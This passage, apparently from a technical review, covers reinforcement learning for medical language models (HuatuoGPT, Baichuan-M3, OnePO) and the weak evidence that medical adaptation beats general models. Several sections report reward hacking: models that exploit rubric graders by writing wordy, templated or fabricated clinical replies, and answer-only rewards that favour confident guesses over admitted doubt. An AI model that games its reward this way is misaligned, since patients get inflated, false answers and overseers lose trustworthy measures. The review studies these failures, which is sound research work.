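The starting model scored 58.4%, so training on the correct options did not improve it. Long reasoning helped even without RL, and RL added 3.6 points with long reasoning, 2.6 with short reasoning and 1.1 with bare answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer text gives RL more ways to find a better solution. The models averaged 712 tokens per question with long reasoning and 82 with no reasoning.

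The comparison has some weaknesses. The short reasoning was GPT-4o's first attempt, before any correction, so some of it may have ended in a wrong answer. The RL stage also used 20,000 questions not used in SFT, so its gain reflects new data as well as a new method. GPQA, the smallest test, accounts for a good part of that gain. Without it, RL added 2.8 points to long reasoning.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on GPT-4o's reasoning paths helped the larger model much less than the smaller one. On a slightly different set of averages, SFT raised the 8-billion-parameter model by 4.4 points and the 70-billion-parameter model by 0.7, while RL added 4.1 points to the smaller model and 2.4 to the larger. Perhaps the larger model's reasoning was already nearly as good as the reasoning in the examples.

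### Copied reasoning without RL

If most of the benefit came from long reasoning, a developer might skip RL and train on a better model's reasoning instead. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *m1*, using DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese reasoning model, as the teacher. They collected 196,000 questions and kept the roughly 37,000 that neither of two Qwen models could answer. DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered about 23,000 of these, and its reasoning on them became the SFT data.

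The m1 model with 7 billion parameters averaged 60.3% over ten test sets, compared with 57.5% for a HuatuoGPT-o1 model of the same size. A version trained on only 1,000 examples averaged 57.8%. The largest HuatuoGPT-o1 models averaged 70.0% and 71.1%, higher than the largest m1 model's 68.2%. That m1 model has less than half as many parameters and was also trained on only 1,000 examples.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because the teacher and the questions differ too. DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned to reason through RL, so the m1 result shows that a small model can copy much of what a large one learned that way. *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) offers a cleaner test. It first trained models on m1's 23,000 examples, then gave them either more SFT or RL on the same 7,627 hard questions. SFT followed by RL consistently beat SFT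 or RL alone.

*MedReason* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) also used GPT-4o as the teacher but changed how it produced the reasoning. For each question, a program found terms from the question and the answer in a medical knowledge graph, then looked for the shortest chains of links between them. One chain links difficulty walking to ataxia (poor coordination), and ataxia to medulloblastoma, a brain tumour. GPT-4o chose the relevant chains and wrote an explanation based on them. The team kept only the explanations from which GPT-4o could reach the right answer, 32,682 of about 45,000.

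Their results allow a comparison of four models that all began as the same 8-billion-parameter Llama:

| Training | Average on six tests |
|---|---|
| SFT on HuatuoGPT-o1's reasoning | 54.1% |
| SFT on MedReason's reasoning | 55.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1's SFT, then RL | 55.9% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1's SFT and RL, then SFT on MedReason's reasoning | 57.3% |

RL added about twice as much as changing the reasoning data did, and the two gains seem largely additive. The gain from changing the data slightly overstates the knowledge graph's benefit, because MedReason also has more examples and takes some of them from the collection behind MedXpertQA, one of the tests. Doctors in seven specialties compared the two sets of explanations without knowing their source and preferred MedReason's in every specialty.

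More reasoning cannot replace missing knowledge. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving beyond about 4,000 tokens of reasoning. When they forced a model to continue by replacing the end of its reasoning with "Wait", it sometimes abandoned a correct answer. In one case it had correctly named the artery that stops a fused kidney from rising in the embryo, then made a false claim and changed its answer.

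### Simulated patients and generated rubrics

Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, extended RL beyond questions with a single answer. In *Baichuan-M2*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that a verifier built on exam questions cannot capture a real consultation. After SFT, they trained their 32-billion-parameter model with RL on checkable questions, then on open questions with rubrics, and finally on conversations with a simulated patient.

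A language model played each patient from a script based on a real, de-identified medical record, with a personality and social background added. Early versions gave details the doctor had not asked for, contradicted the record, or ended the conversation at the wrong time. The team divided the work among three modules, one to write the patient's replies, one to check them against the record, and one to decide when to end the conversation.

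A second model wrote the rubrics. Clinicians selected and weighted examples to train it, because rubrics from a general language model had been too uniform and sometimes missed the main point of a case. On 100 cases, 92.7% of the second model's criteria matched the clinicians' choices. The comparison was lenient, because a criterion counted as a match if it addressed the same aspect of the reply, and GPT-4.1 judged the matches.

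At each training step, the rubric generator read part of a conversation and wrote criteria for the doctor's next reply. Each criterion has a weight $w_i$ between −10 and 10, and a judge model sets $a_i$ to 1 if the reply meets it and 0 otherwise. In the form used for the next Baichuan model, the reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_i w_i a_i-\sum_{w_i<0}w_i}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

The invented stomachache rubric from earlier gives 8 points for asking about the pain, 5 for naming urgent signs and −6 for needless antibiotics. The doctor's short questions earn $(8+6)/19=0.74$, and ChatGPT's list of advice earns $(5+6)/19=0.58$. An empty reply still earns $6/19=0.32$ for not recommending antibiotics, but this does no harm because RL compares replies to the same prompt.

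Models trained on rubrics tend to mention everything. Baichuan-M2's training therefore rewarded brevity with a bonus of $4/\sqrt{\text{length}}$, but only for replies that were among the best in their group, and only if the group as a whole was good enough. A 400-token reply would get 0.2 and a 1,600-token reply 0.1. Baichuan-M2 scored 34.7 on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. At the time, GPT-5 was the only other model above 32.

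The rubrics had a more serious fault. In *Baichuan-M3*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that training on them was highly susceptible to reward hacking, where the model found ways to score well without reasoning well. The model became wordy, fell back on defensive templates and invented clinical details. They blamed the use of rubrics that were based only on the question and stayed the same while the model learned to exploit them.

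The Baichuan-M3 team added criteria based on the model's own recent replies. An AI agent looked for flaws in high-scoring answers and drafted new criteria, which human experts reviewed. A criterion came into use if the model often violated it, and it was retired once the violations stopped.

They also divided each consultation into questioning, possible diagnoses, tests and a final diagnosis, with a separate reward for each. During questioning, a penalty applies only to the exchange that caused it. Suppose a conversation scores 0.7 in a group with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Its ordinary exchanges get an advantage of $(0.7-0.6)/0.1=1$, so training makes them more likely. If one exchange repeats a question and the penalty multiplies its score by 0.1, its advantage is $(0.07-0.6)/0.1=-5.3$, so training makes it much less likely.

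To reduce invented details, another system split replies into single claims and searched medical sources for evidence. False or unsupported claims lowered the reward, but the penalty had little effect until the rubric score approached 0.85, so that the model wouldn't learn to avoid it by writing very little. This method cut the share of refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45%, while the HealthBench score fell from 66.2 to 65.1. The test used a stricter version of the checking system used in training, so an independent check might find a smaller improvement.

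Baichuan-M3 scored 65.1, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 63.3. This 1.8-point lead is weak evidence that Baichuan-M3 is better, because Chen and colleagues' HuatuoGPT-3 paper reported a score of 59.9 for GPT-5.2, 3.4 points lower. The gap was wider on ScanBench, Baichuan's own test of 303 simulated cases. Baichuan-M3 scored 74.9 for questioning the patient, GPT-5.2 scored 62.5, and experienced hospital doctors scored more than 20 points below Baichuan-M3. The test rewards covering a checklist that averages 29 items per case, but a busy doctor may have good reasons to ask fewer questions.

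### Right answers by wrong reasoning

A reward for a correct final answer is the same whether the model reasoned soundly or guessed. The search that produced HuatuoGPT-o1's SFT data let GPT-4o try up to 12 answers per question. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being right, at least one would be right 93% of the time, and the lucky guess would appear in the rewritten reasoning as the result of careful thought.

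Wu and colleagues found a factual error in that data. The question is which treatment for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure, is common but unproven, and the reference answer is inhaled nitric oxide. GPT-4o's reasoning includes the claim that early steroids are not strongly effective, which contradicts clinical guidance. The printed excerpt ends with the choice of steroids, so the verifier may have accepted a wrong answer as well as a false step.

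The reward also discourages expressing doubt. Answering "I don't know" scores 0.1, the same as a wrong diagnosis, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.145 on average. In another example from Wu and colleagues, the patient is a newborn with a high-pitched cry. HuatuoGPT-o1's reasoning correctly links cri-du-chat syndrome to a cat-like cry, but rules out the diagnosis because this cry is "high-pitched, not like a cat". The model instead gives an incorrect answer and describes itself as "pretty confident" in it.

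Rewarding correct answers can still improve the reasoning indirectly, because false steps lead to wrong answers more often than true ones do. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) scored the factual correctness of models' reasoning steps and found that RL raised it by 12.4 points when used alone and by 2.2 points after SFT. Developers can also measure the reasoning directly. *MedCaseReasoning* (2025) counts how many of the reasons clinicians gave in published case reports appear in a model's reasoning. SFT on those reasons improved both this measure and diagnostic accuracy.

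### Exam questions and consultations

Making an exam question checkable also makes it less like a consultation. Chen and colleagues removed ambiguous questions, but a real patient's complaint is often ambiguous. The written case also supplies the history and test results, so the model doesn't practice asking for them. Chen and colleagues later trained a model on checkable answers alone, as a comparison for HuatuoGPT-3. This comparison model did well on exams, but its open-ended replies barely improved.

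Keeping only the questions that a teacher model answers correctly also removes hard cases. DeepSeek-R1 failed on roughly 14,000 of m1's 37,000 difficult questions, and Huang and colleagues dropped them all. Some probably had faulty reference answers. Others may have concerned diseases on which DeepSeek-R1 performs poorly, where a student model most needs training data from another source. RL can still use these questions because it needs only the reference answer, but the cold-start problem limits what the model learns from them.

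### Patients played by a language model

A model trained on simulated patients can adapt to the habits of the model playing them. Language models tend to answer directly and in complete sentences, whereas a frightened patient may misunderstand the question, forget a date or conceal how much they drink. Developers can script such behaviour, but when Dou and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 personalities to play, it disclosed more unnecessary information and stuck less closely to the medical record.

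The Baichuan-M3 team made its simulated patients simpler because talkative, proactive ones had made the conversations unstable. The new patients mostly waited for questions. In a quarter of the training conversations, the doctor model started from an earlier exchange that ended with an anxious question from the patient. The team hid this exchange from the patient model, which might have copied its style and stopped behaving passively. The doctor model therefore got some practice with interruptions, but little with patients who keep steering the conversation.

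ScanBench also uses a simulated patient, and GPT-4.1 judges whether the doctor has covered the checklist. If that patient behaves like the ones in training, Baichuan-M3 has an advantage over GPT-5.2 and over the human doctors, who learned their questioning from real people. Repeating the test with actors as patients would show how much of its lead comes from that similarity.

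## HuatuoGPT-3 and teacher answers that are dropped during training

HuatuoGPT-o1 went through SFT before RL, which eased the cold-start problem. HuatuoGPT-3 skips SFT. During RL, Chen and colleagues add one answer from a teacher model to the model's own answers to each question, and drop the teacher's answer once the model can match it.

HuatuoGPT-3 skips SFT for two reasons. SFT may make a model's answers more alike, which leaves RL with less variety to choose from. Using fewer training stages is also meant to reduce forgetting, as in HuatuoGPT-II. The new method is called One-stage Policy Optimization (OnePO).

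### Advantages within a group

OnePO extends GRPO, a widely used form of RL. For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, eight in this case, and answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$. Its group-relative advantage is its distance from the group's average, in standard deviations:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The four replies to "I have a stomachache" scored 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation is 0.23, so their advantages are −0.85, −0.43, −0.43 and 1.71. Every token in a reply gets the same advantage, so training makes all the tokens of the fourth reply more likely, including those in any false sentence.

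If all the answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This often happens when a base model tries hard questions. Mixed-policy RL tries to solve this by swapping a teacher's answer into the group. A good teacher answer gets a high advantage, so the model should learn from it. Chen and colleagues found two reasons why this works poorly.

### Why unfamiliar tokens are learned slowly

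Let $\pi$ be the model's current probability for one token of an answer. GRPO tries to increase $\hat A\,\pi/b$, where $b$ is a fixed reference value. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the update, is

$$\nabla\!\left(\hat A\,\frac{\pi}{b}\right)=\hat A\,\frac{\pi}{b}\,\nabla\log\pi$$

For the model's own answers, $b$ is $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the token's probability when the model wrote the answer, so the ratio $\pi/b$ starts at 1. GRPO ignores increases in the ratio beyond a limit, here 1.28, to keep any one batch from changing the model too much.

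That limit is too tight for words in the teacher's answers that the student model is unlikely to produce. A token with a probability of 0.001 would reach the limit at 0.00128. Even if the token appeared in every round of training and its probability grew by 28% each time, it would need 19 rounds to reach 0.1.

LUFFY, an earlier mixed-policy method, in practice sets $b=1$ for the teacher's answers. This avoids the tight limit, but the gradient becomes $\hat A\,\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, so tokens with a small probability $\pi$ get smaller updates. Chen and colleagues call this gradient starvation. SFT doesn't have this problem because its gradient, $\nabla\log\pi$, isn't multiplied by $\pi$.

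OnePO makes two changes to the formula for teacher answers. It puts a floor of $c=0.1$ under the reference value, and multiplies the result by a rescaling factor $g$:

$$r_{\text{off}}=\frac{\pi}{\max(\pi_{\text{old}},\,c)},\qquad g=\begin{cases}c/\bar\pi & \text{if } \hat A>0 \text{ and } \pi_{\text{old}}<c\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\bar\pi$ has the same value as $\pi$, but the training program treats it as a constant when it computes the gradient. For an unfamiliar token in a good answer, the two values of $c$ cancel:

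$$\hat A\,\frac{\pi}{c}\cdot\frac{c}{\bar\pi}=\hat A\,\frac{\pi}{\bar\pi},\qquad\text{with gradient } \hat A\,\nabla\log\pi$$

This is the SFT gradient multiplied by the answer's advantage. The floor still matters because it raises the limit on the token's probability from 0.00128 to 0.128.

A token with a probability of 0.001 illustrates the difference. The derivative of $\pi$ with respect to the token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, is $\pi(1-\pi)$. With an advantage of 1, the LUFFY-style gradient on the logit is $0.001\times0.999=0.000999$. In OnePO, the floor alone would make it ten times as large, at 0.00999, and multiplying by $g=0.1/0.001=100$ raises it to 0.999.

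Suppose each update adds twice the gradient to the logit. After three updates, the LUFFY-style probability is 0.001006, and it takes about 500 to reach 0.1. With OnePO, the probability goes from 0.001 to 0.007, then 0.05, then 0.26. It has then passed the limit of 0.128, so this answer has no further effect on the token in that round. In the next round the token starts above 0.1, both corrections switch off, and the ordinary GRPO formula applies. (Common training programs rescale their updates, so in practice the unfamiliar token suffers because its gradient is small compared with those of other tokens.)

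### When the teacher falls behind

The second problem appears after the model has improved. Suppose a teacher's answer that scores 0.7 replaces one of the stomachache replies that scored 0.3. The group's scores are now 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. The teacher's answer gets an advantage of 0.78, and the advantage of the model's own better answer falls from 1.71 to 1.18. The model is now learning to imitate an answer worse than one it can already write. If the teacher's answer replaces the 0.8 reply instead, the model can't learn from its best answer at all. Chen and colleagues call this problem teacher-distribution anchoring.

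Their remedy, teacher retirement, keeps the teacher's answer only if it beats all of the model's:

$$o_{\text{teacher}}\text{ stays}\iff R(o_{\text{teacher}})>\max_i R(o_i)$$

where $R$ is the reward. An answer that passes this test replaces one of the model's eight answers at random. As the model improves, fewer teacher answers pass, and training gradually becomes ordinary GRPO without a fixed schedule.

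All correct answers to an exam question earn the same reward, so one correct answer among the model's eight at least ties with the teacher's, and this rule then drops the teacher's answer. A model guessing among four options would get at least one of its eight answers right 90% of the time, so the teacher probably contributes directly to few multiple-choice questions. *OnePO* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the work, describes a slightly different rule that drops a teacher's answer only if it scores below the model's best. Under that rule, a correct teacher answer would stay in the group indefinitely.

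### The invented drug

Chen and colleagues tested whether a model can learn a fact it has never seen by training it on a single question, "What is the most powerful medicine of 2026?", with a teacher's answer that praised a fictional drug called AHA-Medicine. GPT-4.1-mini judged the model's responses, which earned a reward of 0.5 for repeating the claim and 1.0 for recognising that the drug was fictitious.

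RL without a teacher failed because the model never generated the name. Ordinary mixed-policy RL stayed near zero even though the teacher's answer contained the name. SFT followed by RL plateaued at 0.5. OnePO passed 0.5 after seven steps and later reached 1.0.

The measured probabilities of the name closely fit the explanation. At the start, the model gave the tokens of "AHA-Medicine" an average log-probability of −6.97, or a probability of about 0.0009 per token. By the eighth step, this had risen to 0.99 with OnePO, but only to 0.0013 without rescaling. Removing either the floor or the rescaling kept the model from learning the claim within 100 steps.

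The SFT result is less informative about real training. A model trained repeatedly on one answer to one question will give that answer every time, which leaves RL with nothing better to reward. An SFT set with thousands of different questions is much less extreme. The judge also rewarded the model for saying that the drug was fictitious, so the model didn't discover this by reasoning alone.

The test also shows how quickly a model can learn something false through OnePO. In real training, no judge gives the model a higher reward for spotting the teacher's mistake. If a teacher's answer scores well overall but contains a wrong dose, OnePO makes the model more likely to repeat the wrong dose along with the rest of the answer.

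### SFT and RL with the same teacher

The main experiments started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 8 billion parameters. Half of the 20,000 training questions were multiple-choice questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, and the other half were open-ended questions with rubrics. Every method that used a teacher received the same answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat. Medbullets is a set of exam-style questions with five options each.

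| Training | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | Medbullets | MedXpertQA (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 | 0.0 | 30.7 | 11.7 |
| SFT | 30.4 | 4.8 | 49.7 | 21.7 |
| RL without a teacher | 59.8 | 25.2 | 48.1 | 20.0 |
| SFT, then RL | 63.6 | 37.3 | 61.9 | 21.5 |
| OnePO | 65.4 | 39.1 | 64.0 | 24.9 |
| *The teacher, GPT-5 Chat* | 51.9 | 23.4 | 81.5 | 45.3 |

RL accounts for most of the improvement on HealthBench, and a teacher helps more on the hard conversations and on Medbullets. OnePO's advantage over SFT followed by RL is much smaller, at 1.8 points on HealthBench. It was 2.7 points (67.2 against 64.5) with DeepSeek-V3.2, which writes out its reasoning, as the teacher. OnePO scored higher on every medical test with both teachers, and on writing and law in smaller experiments.

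The comparison is probably somewhat biased towards OnePO, because Chen and colleagues chose the floor of 0.1 after trying six values and reporting their scores on the same tests. A floor of 0.05 gave 64.8 on HealthBench, still ahead of SFT and RL, but 0.2 gave 62.1, which is behind. They also don't report repeated training runs, so the normal variation between runs is unknown.

SFT may have done worse than it should have. A perfect copy of GPT-5 Chat would score about 51.9 on HealthBench, but the SFT model scored only 30.4. Chen and colleagues suggest that it learned the teacher's style without learning to meet criteria it hadn't seen. It may also have been trained too little. They used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$ for all methods in the small pilot experiments, but don't clearly state the rate for SFT in the main experiments.

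That detail matters because poor SFT has misled researchers before. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) re-examined five methods that mix teacher answers into RL for mathematics. Some earlier comparisons had used SFT software with a bug that discarded most of each batch's gradients. Fixing this and a smaller bug raised the average SFT score from 48.3 to 54.0. In another comparison, a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ had lowered the SFT score by about 5.5 points compared with a rate ten times as high.

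With these problems fixed, SFT followed by RL averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, compared with 53.2 for the best mixed-policy method. Limozin and colleagues didn't test OnePO, and there is no evidence that the HuatuoGPT-3 experiments had the same bugs. But a better SFT stage could erase a lead of only two or three points over SFT and RL.

Their results also support part of the argument for OnePO. When they used Llama-3.1-8B, which had less mathematical knowledge than their Qwen model, the rewards under LUFFY stayed almost flat for 500 steps, as gradient starvation would produce. Starting with SFT and using OnePO are two ways to avoid it.

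### What the teacher contributes

OnePO's HealthBench score fell from 65.4 to 57.3 without rescaling and to 49.1 without the floor. RL with no teacher scored 59.8, higher than both. This is probably because a teacher answer lowers the advantage of the model's own answers even when the model can't learn from it. For example, if a teacher answer scoring 0.9 replaces one of the stomachache replies that scored 0.3, the advantage of the model's best reply falls from 1.71 to 0.82.

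The model trained with every teacher answer kept throughout scored 52.7, close to the teacher's own 51.9. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was stuck at the teacher's level, but the same model scored below the teacher on HealthBench Hard (18.6) and MedXpertQA (20.3). Their experiments with looser rules, which kept a teacher answer if it beat the average or the worst of the model's answers, are better evidence. The more teacher answers a rule kept, the earlier the model stopped improving.

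OnePO doesn't need a strong teacher. When the teacher was Qwen3-8B, a chat model of the same family and size as the student, OnePO reached 66.0 on HealthBench. This is slightly more than with GPT-5 Chat, even though Qwen3-8B itself scores only 45.9. Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning and GPT-5 Chat did not, so the student may gain more from seeing how to work through a case than from the teacher's medical facts.

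### Better replies without much more knowledge

For the released models, the developers used 40,000 open-ended and 30,000 multiple-choice questions. The larger model has 27 billion parameters.

| Model | HealthBench Professional | HealthBench | MedXpertQA (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B (starting model) | 33.3 | 55.5 | 40.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-3-27B | 71.4 | 70.1 | 48.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5 | 57.8 | 64.4 |

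Qwen3.8-27B already gave good replies before this training, so it was evidently not a base model like Qwen3-8B-Base. The claim that RL alone can replace SFT therefore depends on the smaller experiments.

On HealthBench Professional, HuatuoGPT-3-27B beats GPT-6 Astra by 8.9 points, but it trails by 16.3 on MedXpertQA. Training added 38.1 points to the first score and 7.3 to the second. An experiment with the two kinds of reward explains much of this difference. It used Qwen3-8B-Base with GPT-5 Chat as the teacher:

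| Reward | HealthBench | Medbullets | MedXpertQA (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct exam answers only | 24.2 | 64.5 | 24.8 |
| Rubrics only | 63.7 | 44.8 | 12.5 |
| Both | 65.4 | 64.0 | 24.9 |

Training on rubrics alone left the MedXpertQA score at 12.5, barely above the 10 expected from guessing. The model had learned to meet more of the rubrics' criteria, which often requires no new medical knowledge. For example, one training question asks for a letter referring a woman with a swollen artery in her arm to a surgeon. Of the 58 positive points printed for its rubric, 10 are for opening with a sentence that the question supplies and 4 are for addressing the surgeon by name.

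Knowledge seems to depend more on the starting model. The model card for FreedomIntelligence's *HuatuoGPT-3-32B*, an earlier release in the series, lists Qwen3-32B as its starting model. That release scored 70.3 on HealthBench, almost the same as the newer 27-billion-parameter model, but only 28.7 on MedXpertQA. The newer model's starting model already scored 40.8 on MedXpertQA.

The training rubrics also resemble HealthBench's. Chen and colleagues generated them from a HealthBench-style example, followed HealthBench's scoring method, and trained their grader on labels from GPT-4.1, HealthBench's official grader. But physicians wrote the criteria for both HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, and HealthBench Professional uses a different grader, GPT-5.4, so the gains do carry over to rubrics the model hasn't seen.

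The 8-billion-parameter experimental model and the released 9-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT-3 both score 67.2 on HealthBench, but on HealthBench Professional the experimental model scores 37.1 and the released model scores 68.3. This gap is hard to explain because the released model had a newer starting model, more data and richer rubrics, and the paper doesn't separate their effects. Reply length could also matter. HealthBench Professional subtracts 2.94 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000, so a 10,000-character reply loses 23.5 points, but the paper doesn't report how long the models' replies were.

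### Higher scores and worse answers

A model can also raise its rubric score by exploiting the grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions with rubrics from the RubricHub collection, which also supplied 20,000 of the questions for the released HuatuoGPT-3 models. They used either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, then had three leading models check the results.

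With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising while the other judges' scores levelled off. At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria the grader had newly marked as met. All three judges rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% by the end. HealthBench scores peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the judges rejected 15% to 21% throughout, and HealthBench scores kept rising.

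Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit to replies that met only part of a criterion, only implied what it required, or mentioned the right topic without making the right claim. For example, a reply that named a drug but left out the required dose might get full credit.

A better grader cannot account for qualities that the rubric leaves out. Even when the model was trained with the strong grader, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges that saw no rubric preferred the starting model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct, less concise and less relevant. These judges were language models too, so doctors need to confirm the finding.

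Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a test that needs no outside judge and shows when training has stopped helping. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less likely the model would be to produce those answers without it. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four of their runs, the size of the gap closely followed the judges' scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97.

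The exam questions in HuatuoGPT-3's training give it some protection because they reward correct answers regardless of length. But they don't measure how many false statements a long reply to a patient contains. Chen and colleagues rescored one 8-billion-parameter model with three graders and found similar gains of 21.3 to 23.3 points over Qwen3-8B. This makes it less likely that the model learned to exploit the flaws of one grader. But all three graders used the same rubrics, so none could penalize a fault that the rubrics didn't mention.

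### Generated questions, rubrics and grades

Chen and colleagues based the open-ended training questions on published case reports of real patients from PubMed Central. GPT-5 Chat turned each report into a question with up to eight grading criteria. Using case reports should help with rare diseases, since doctors tend to publish unusual cases, but GPT-5 Chat decided what to ask and which details deserved points.

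The instructions GPT-5 Chat received for writing every rubric included an example rubric about leishmaniasis, a skin infection spread by sand flies. One criterion in the example assigns −8 points to a reply that stresses the need to confirm the diagnosis. That is good advice, so the minus sign looks like a mistake, though it may not have affected the rubrics GPT-5 Chat wrote.

Language models then checked each rubric twice against the case report and removed 11.6% of the criteria. A program discarded the 7.4% of questions that had lost three or more criteria. A senior medical student reviewed 130 of the remaining questions with their rubrics and found that four (3.1%) failed. Given the small sample, the true rate could be from about 1% to 8%, or roughly 100 to 800 of the 10,000 questions in the controlled experiments. The student could judge whether a rubric was reasonable, but an experienced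 specialist might have noticed more omissions.

A model with 8 billion parameters did the grading during training because GPT-4.1 would have cost too much. To test it, a doctor labelled 200 cases in which a reply either did or did not meet a criterion. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. The small grader had a kappa of 0.62 and GPT-4.1 had 0.72. If replies met half of the criteria, so that $p_e=0.5$, these would correspond to agreement on 81% and 86% of labels. GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, agreed with the three judges on 83% of medical criteria. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one doctor's labels differ from a panel's verdicts, but they give reason to watch for the same kind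 of exploitation.

In the runs where GPT-5 Chat was the teacher, it wrote the questions, the rubrics and the teacher's answers, and helped check the rubrics. Its answers are likely to cover the points its rubrics reward, so they may score higher and stay in training longer than equally good answers from a doctor. When DeepSeek-V3.2 is the teacher, a different model writes the answers, but the rubrics still reflect what GPT-5 Chat tends to include.

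### Was the variety of answers measured?

Chen and colleagues rate the variety of a model's answers as low after SFT, medium after SFT and RL, and high after OnePO. These ratings come from a conceptual table and rest on earlier research, and they did not measure variety in their own experiments. A direct test would be to sample many replies to the same complaint from each model and count the different diagnoses mentioned.

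The invented-drug experiment offers only indirect support, because it involved one question and an unusually narrow form of SFT. Jiang and colleagues' experiment with copied reasoning traces suggests the opposite, since the student's exam answers apparently became more varied after SFT. The effect of SFT on variety may well differ between exams and open consultations.

RL can also narrow a model's answers, because it shifts probability towards whatever scores best. The main HuatuoGPT-3 runs had no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Rubrics add a risk for rare diseases. If a rubric doesn't mention a blocked intestinal artery as a possible cause of stomach pain, a reply that leaves it out loses no points.

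## Whether adapted models beat the general models they start from

The developers of HuatuoGPT-3 compared it with its starting model and reported much better replies. Many developers of medical models have measured improvement less carefully. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) examined how the developers of nine medical models had measured improvement. Six had compared their model with its starting model, and two of those had partly accounted for the effect of the prompt. None had tested whether the improvement could be due to chance.

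### What a fair comparison needs

A test of medical training should compare two models that differ only in that training. Some developers have instead compared a medical model with GPT-4, which also differs from it in size, design and general training data, so the result can't show the effect of the medical training. The two models also need the same treatment, but Jeong and colleagues found a comparison in which only one had been fine-tuned on MedMCQA.

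Each model also needs its own prompt. A score depends on the question's layout and any worked examples before it, and the best prompt for one model is seldom the best for another. Suppose a model's accuracy varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 110 prompts would beat the average one by about 5 points. A developer who searched for a good prompt only for the medical model could mistake those 5 points for an effect of medical training.

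Exam collections are small enough for chance to matter. Suppose a test has $n$ questions, of which only the medical model gets $b$ right and only the general model gets $c$ right. The difference in accuracy and its standard error are

$$d=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{SE}(d)=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that, of MedQA's 1,273 test questions, only the medical model answers $b=100$ correctly and only the general model answers $c=80$ correctly. The medical model then leads by 1.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.1. The 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 3.6 and includes zero, so the result is a tie.

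Finally, the test questions must not be in the training data. A question in the general pre-training data helps both models, so its effect on the comparison largely cancels out, but one that appears only in the medical training data helps only the medical model.

### The medical models of 2023 and 2024

In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared seven medical language models, each with the general model it was adapted from. The seven were two sizes each of Meditron and OpenBioLLM, plus Clinical Camel, BioMistral and BioMedGPT-LM. They had 7 to 70 billion parameters and were based on versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. Most were trained on PubMed papers.

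For each model and each test, the team combined 11 prompt layouts with ten sets of three worked examples. They tried all 110 combinations on up to 500 validation questions and used the best one on the test. To measure uncertainty, they redrew the test questions at random 10,000 times and recalculated the difference in accuracy between the two models each time. They counted one model as better only if the middle 95% of those differences excluded zero.

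The exam-style questions came from 13 sets, including MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. The 2025 study added three versions of another medical model, Med42, and eight tests based on clinical notes. Some of the new tests require a model to interpret an abbreviation in a particular note, and others require it to identify whether the patient has a condition such as diabetes. The team left Med42 out of the exam comparisons because its developers had trained it on those question sets.

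| Test, with three worked examples | Medical model better | Tie | Starting model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (2024) | 12.1% | 49.8% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes (2025) | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

Two equally good models would each win about 2.5% of such comparisons by chance. The medical models both won and lost more often than chance alone would explain, and they lost two to three times as often as they won. On exams, only BioMistral consistently beat its starting model, and both of those models scored poorly.

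The medical models apparently lost because they chose worse answers, not because medical training made them worse at giving answers in the required form. When Jeong and colleagues allowed the models to produce only the letter of an option, the results were similar. Forgetting may explain the worse choices.

The adapted models' losses on clinical notes are more worrying for hospitals than their losses on exams. Training on papers may do little to prepare a model for how clinicians write notes. None of the ten models had previously been tested on questions about real notes.

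A medical model could still be a better starting point for a hospital that fine-tunes a model for its own task. Jeong and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning each medical model and its general counterpart on each test's training questions. The medical models then scored an average of 1.6 points higher than the general ones on exam questions, but had no significant advantage on clinical notes.

These studies covered only questions with fixed answers, so they don't measure how well the models talk to patients. They also mostly tested one kind of adaptation, continued pre-training on papers, using models that are now old.

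### Newer medical models

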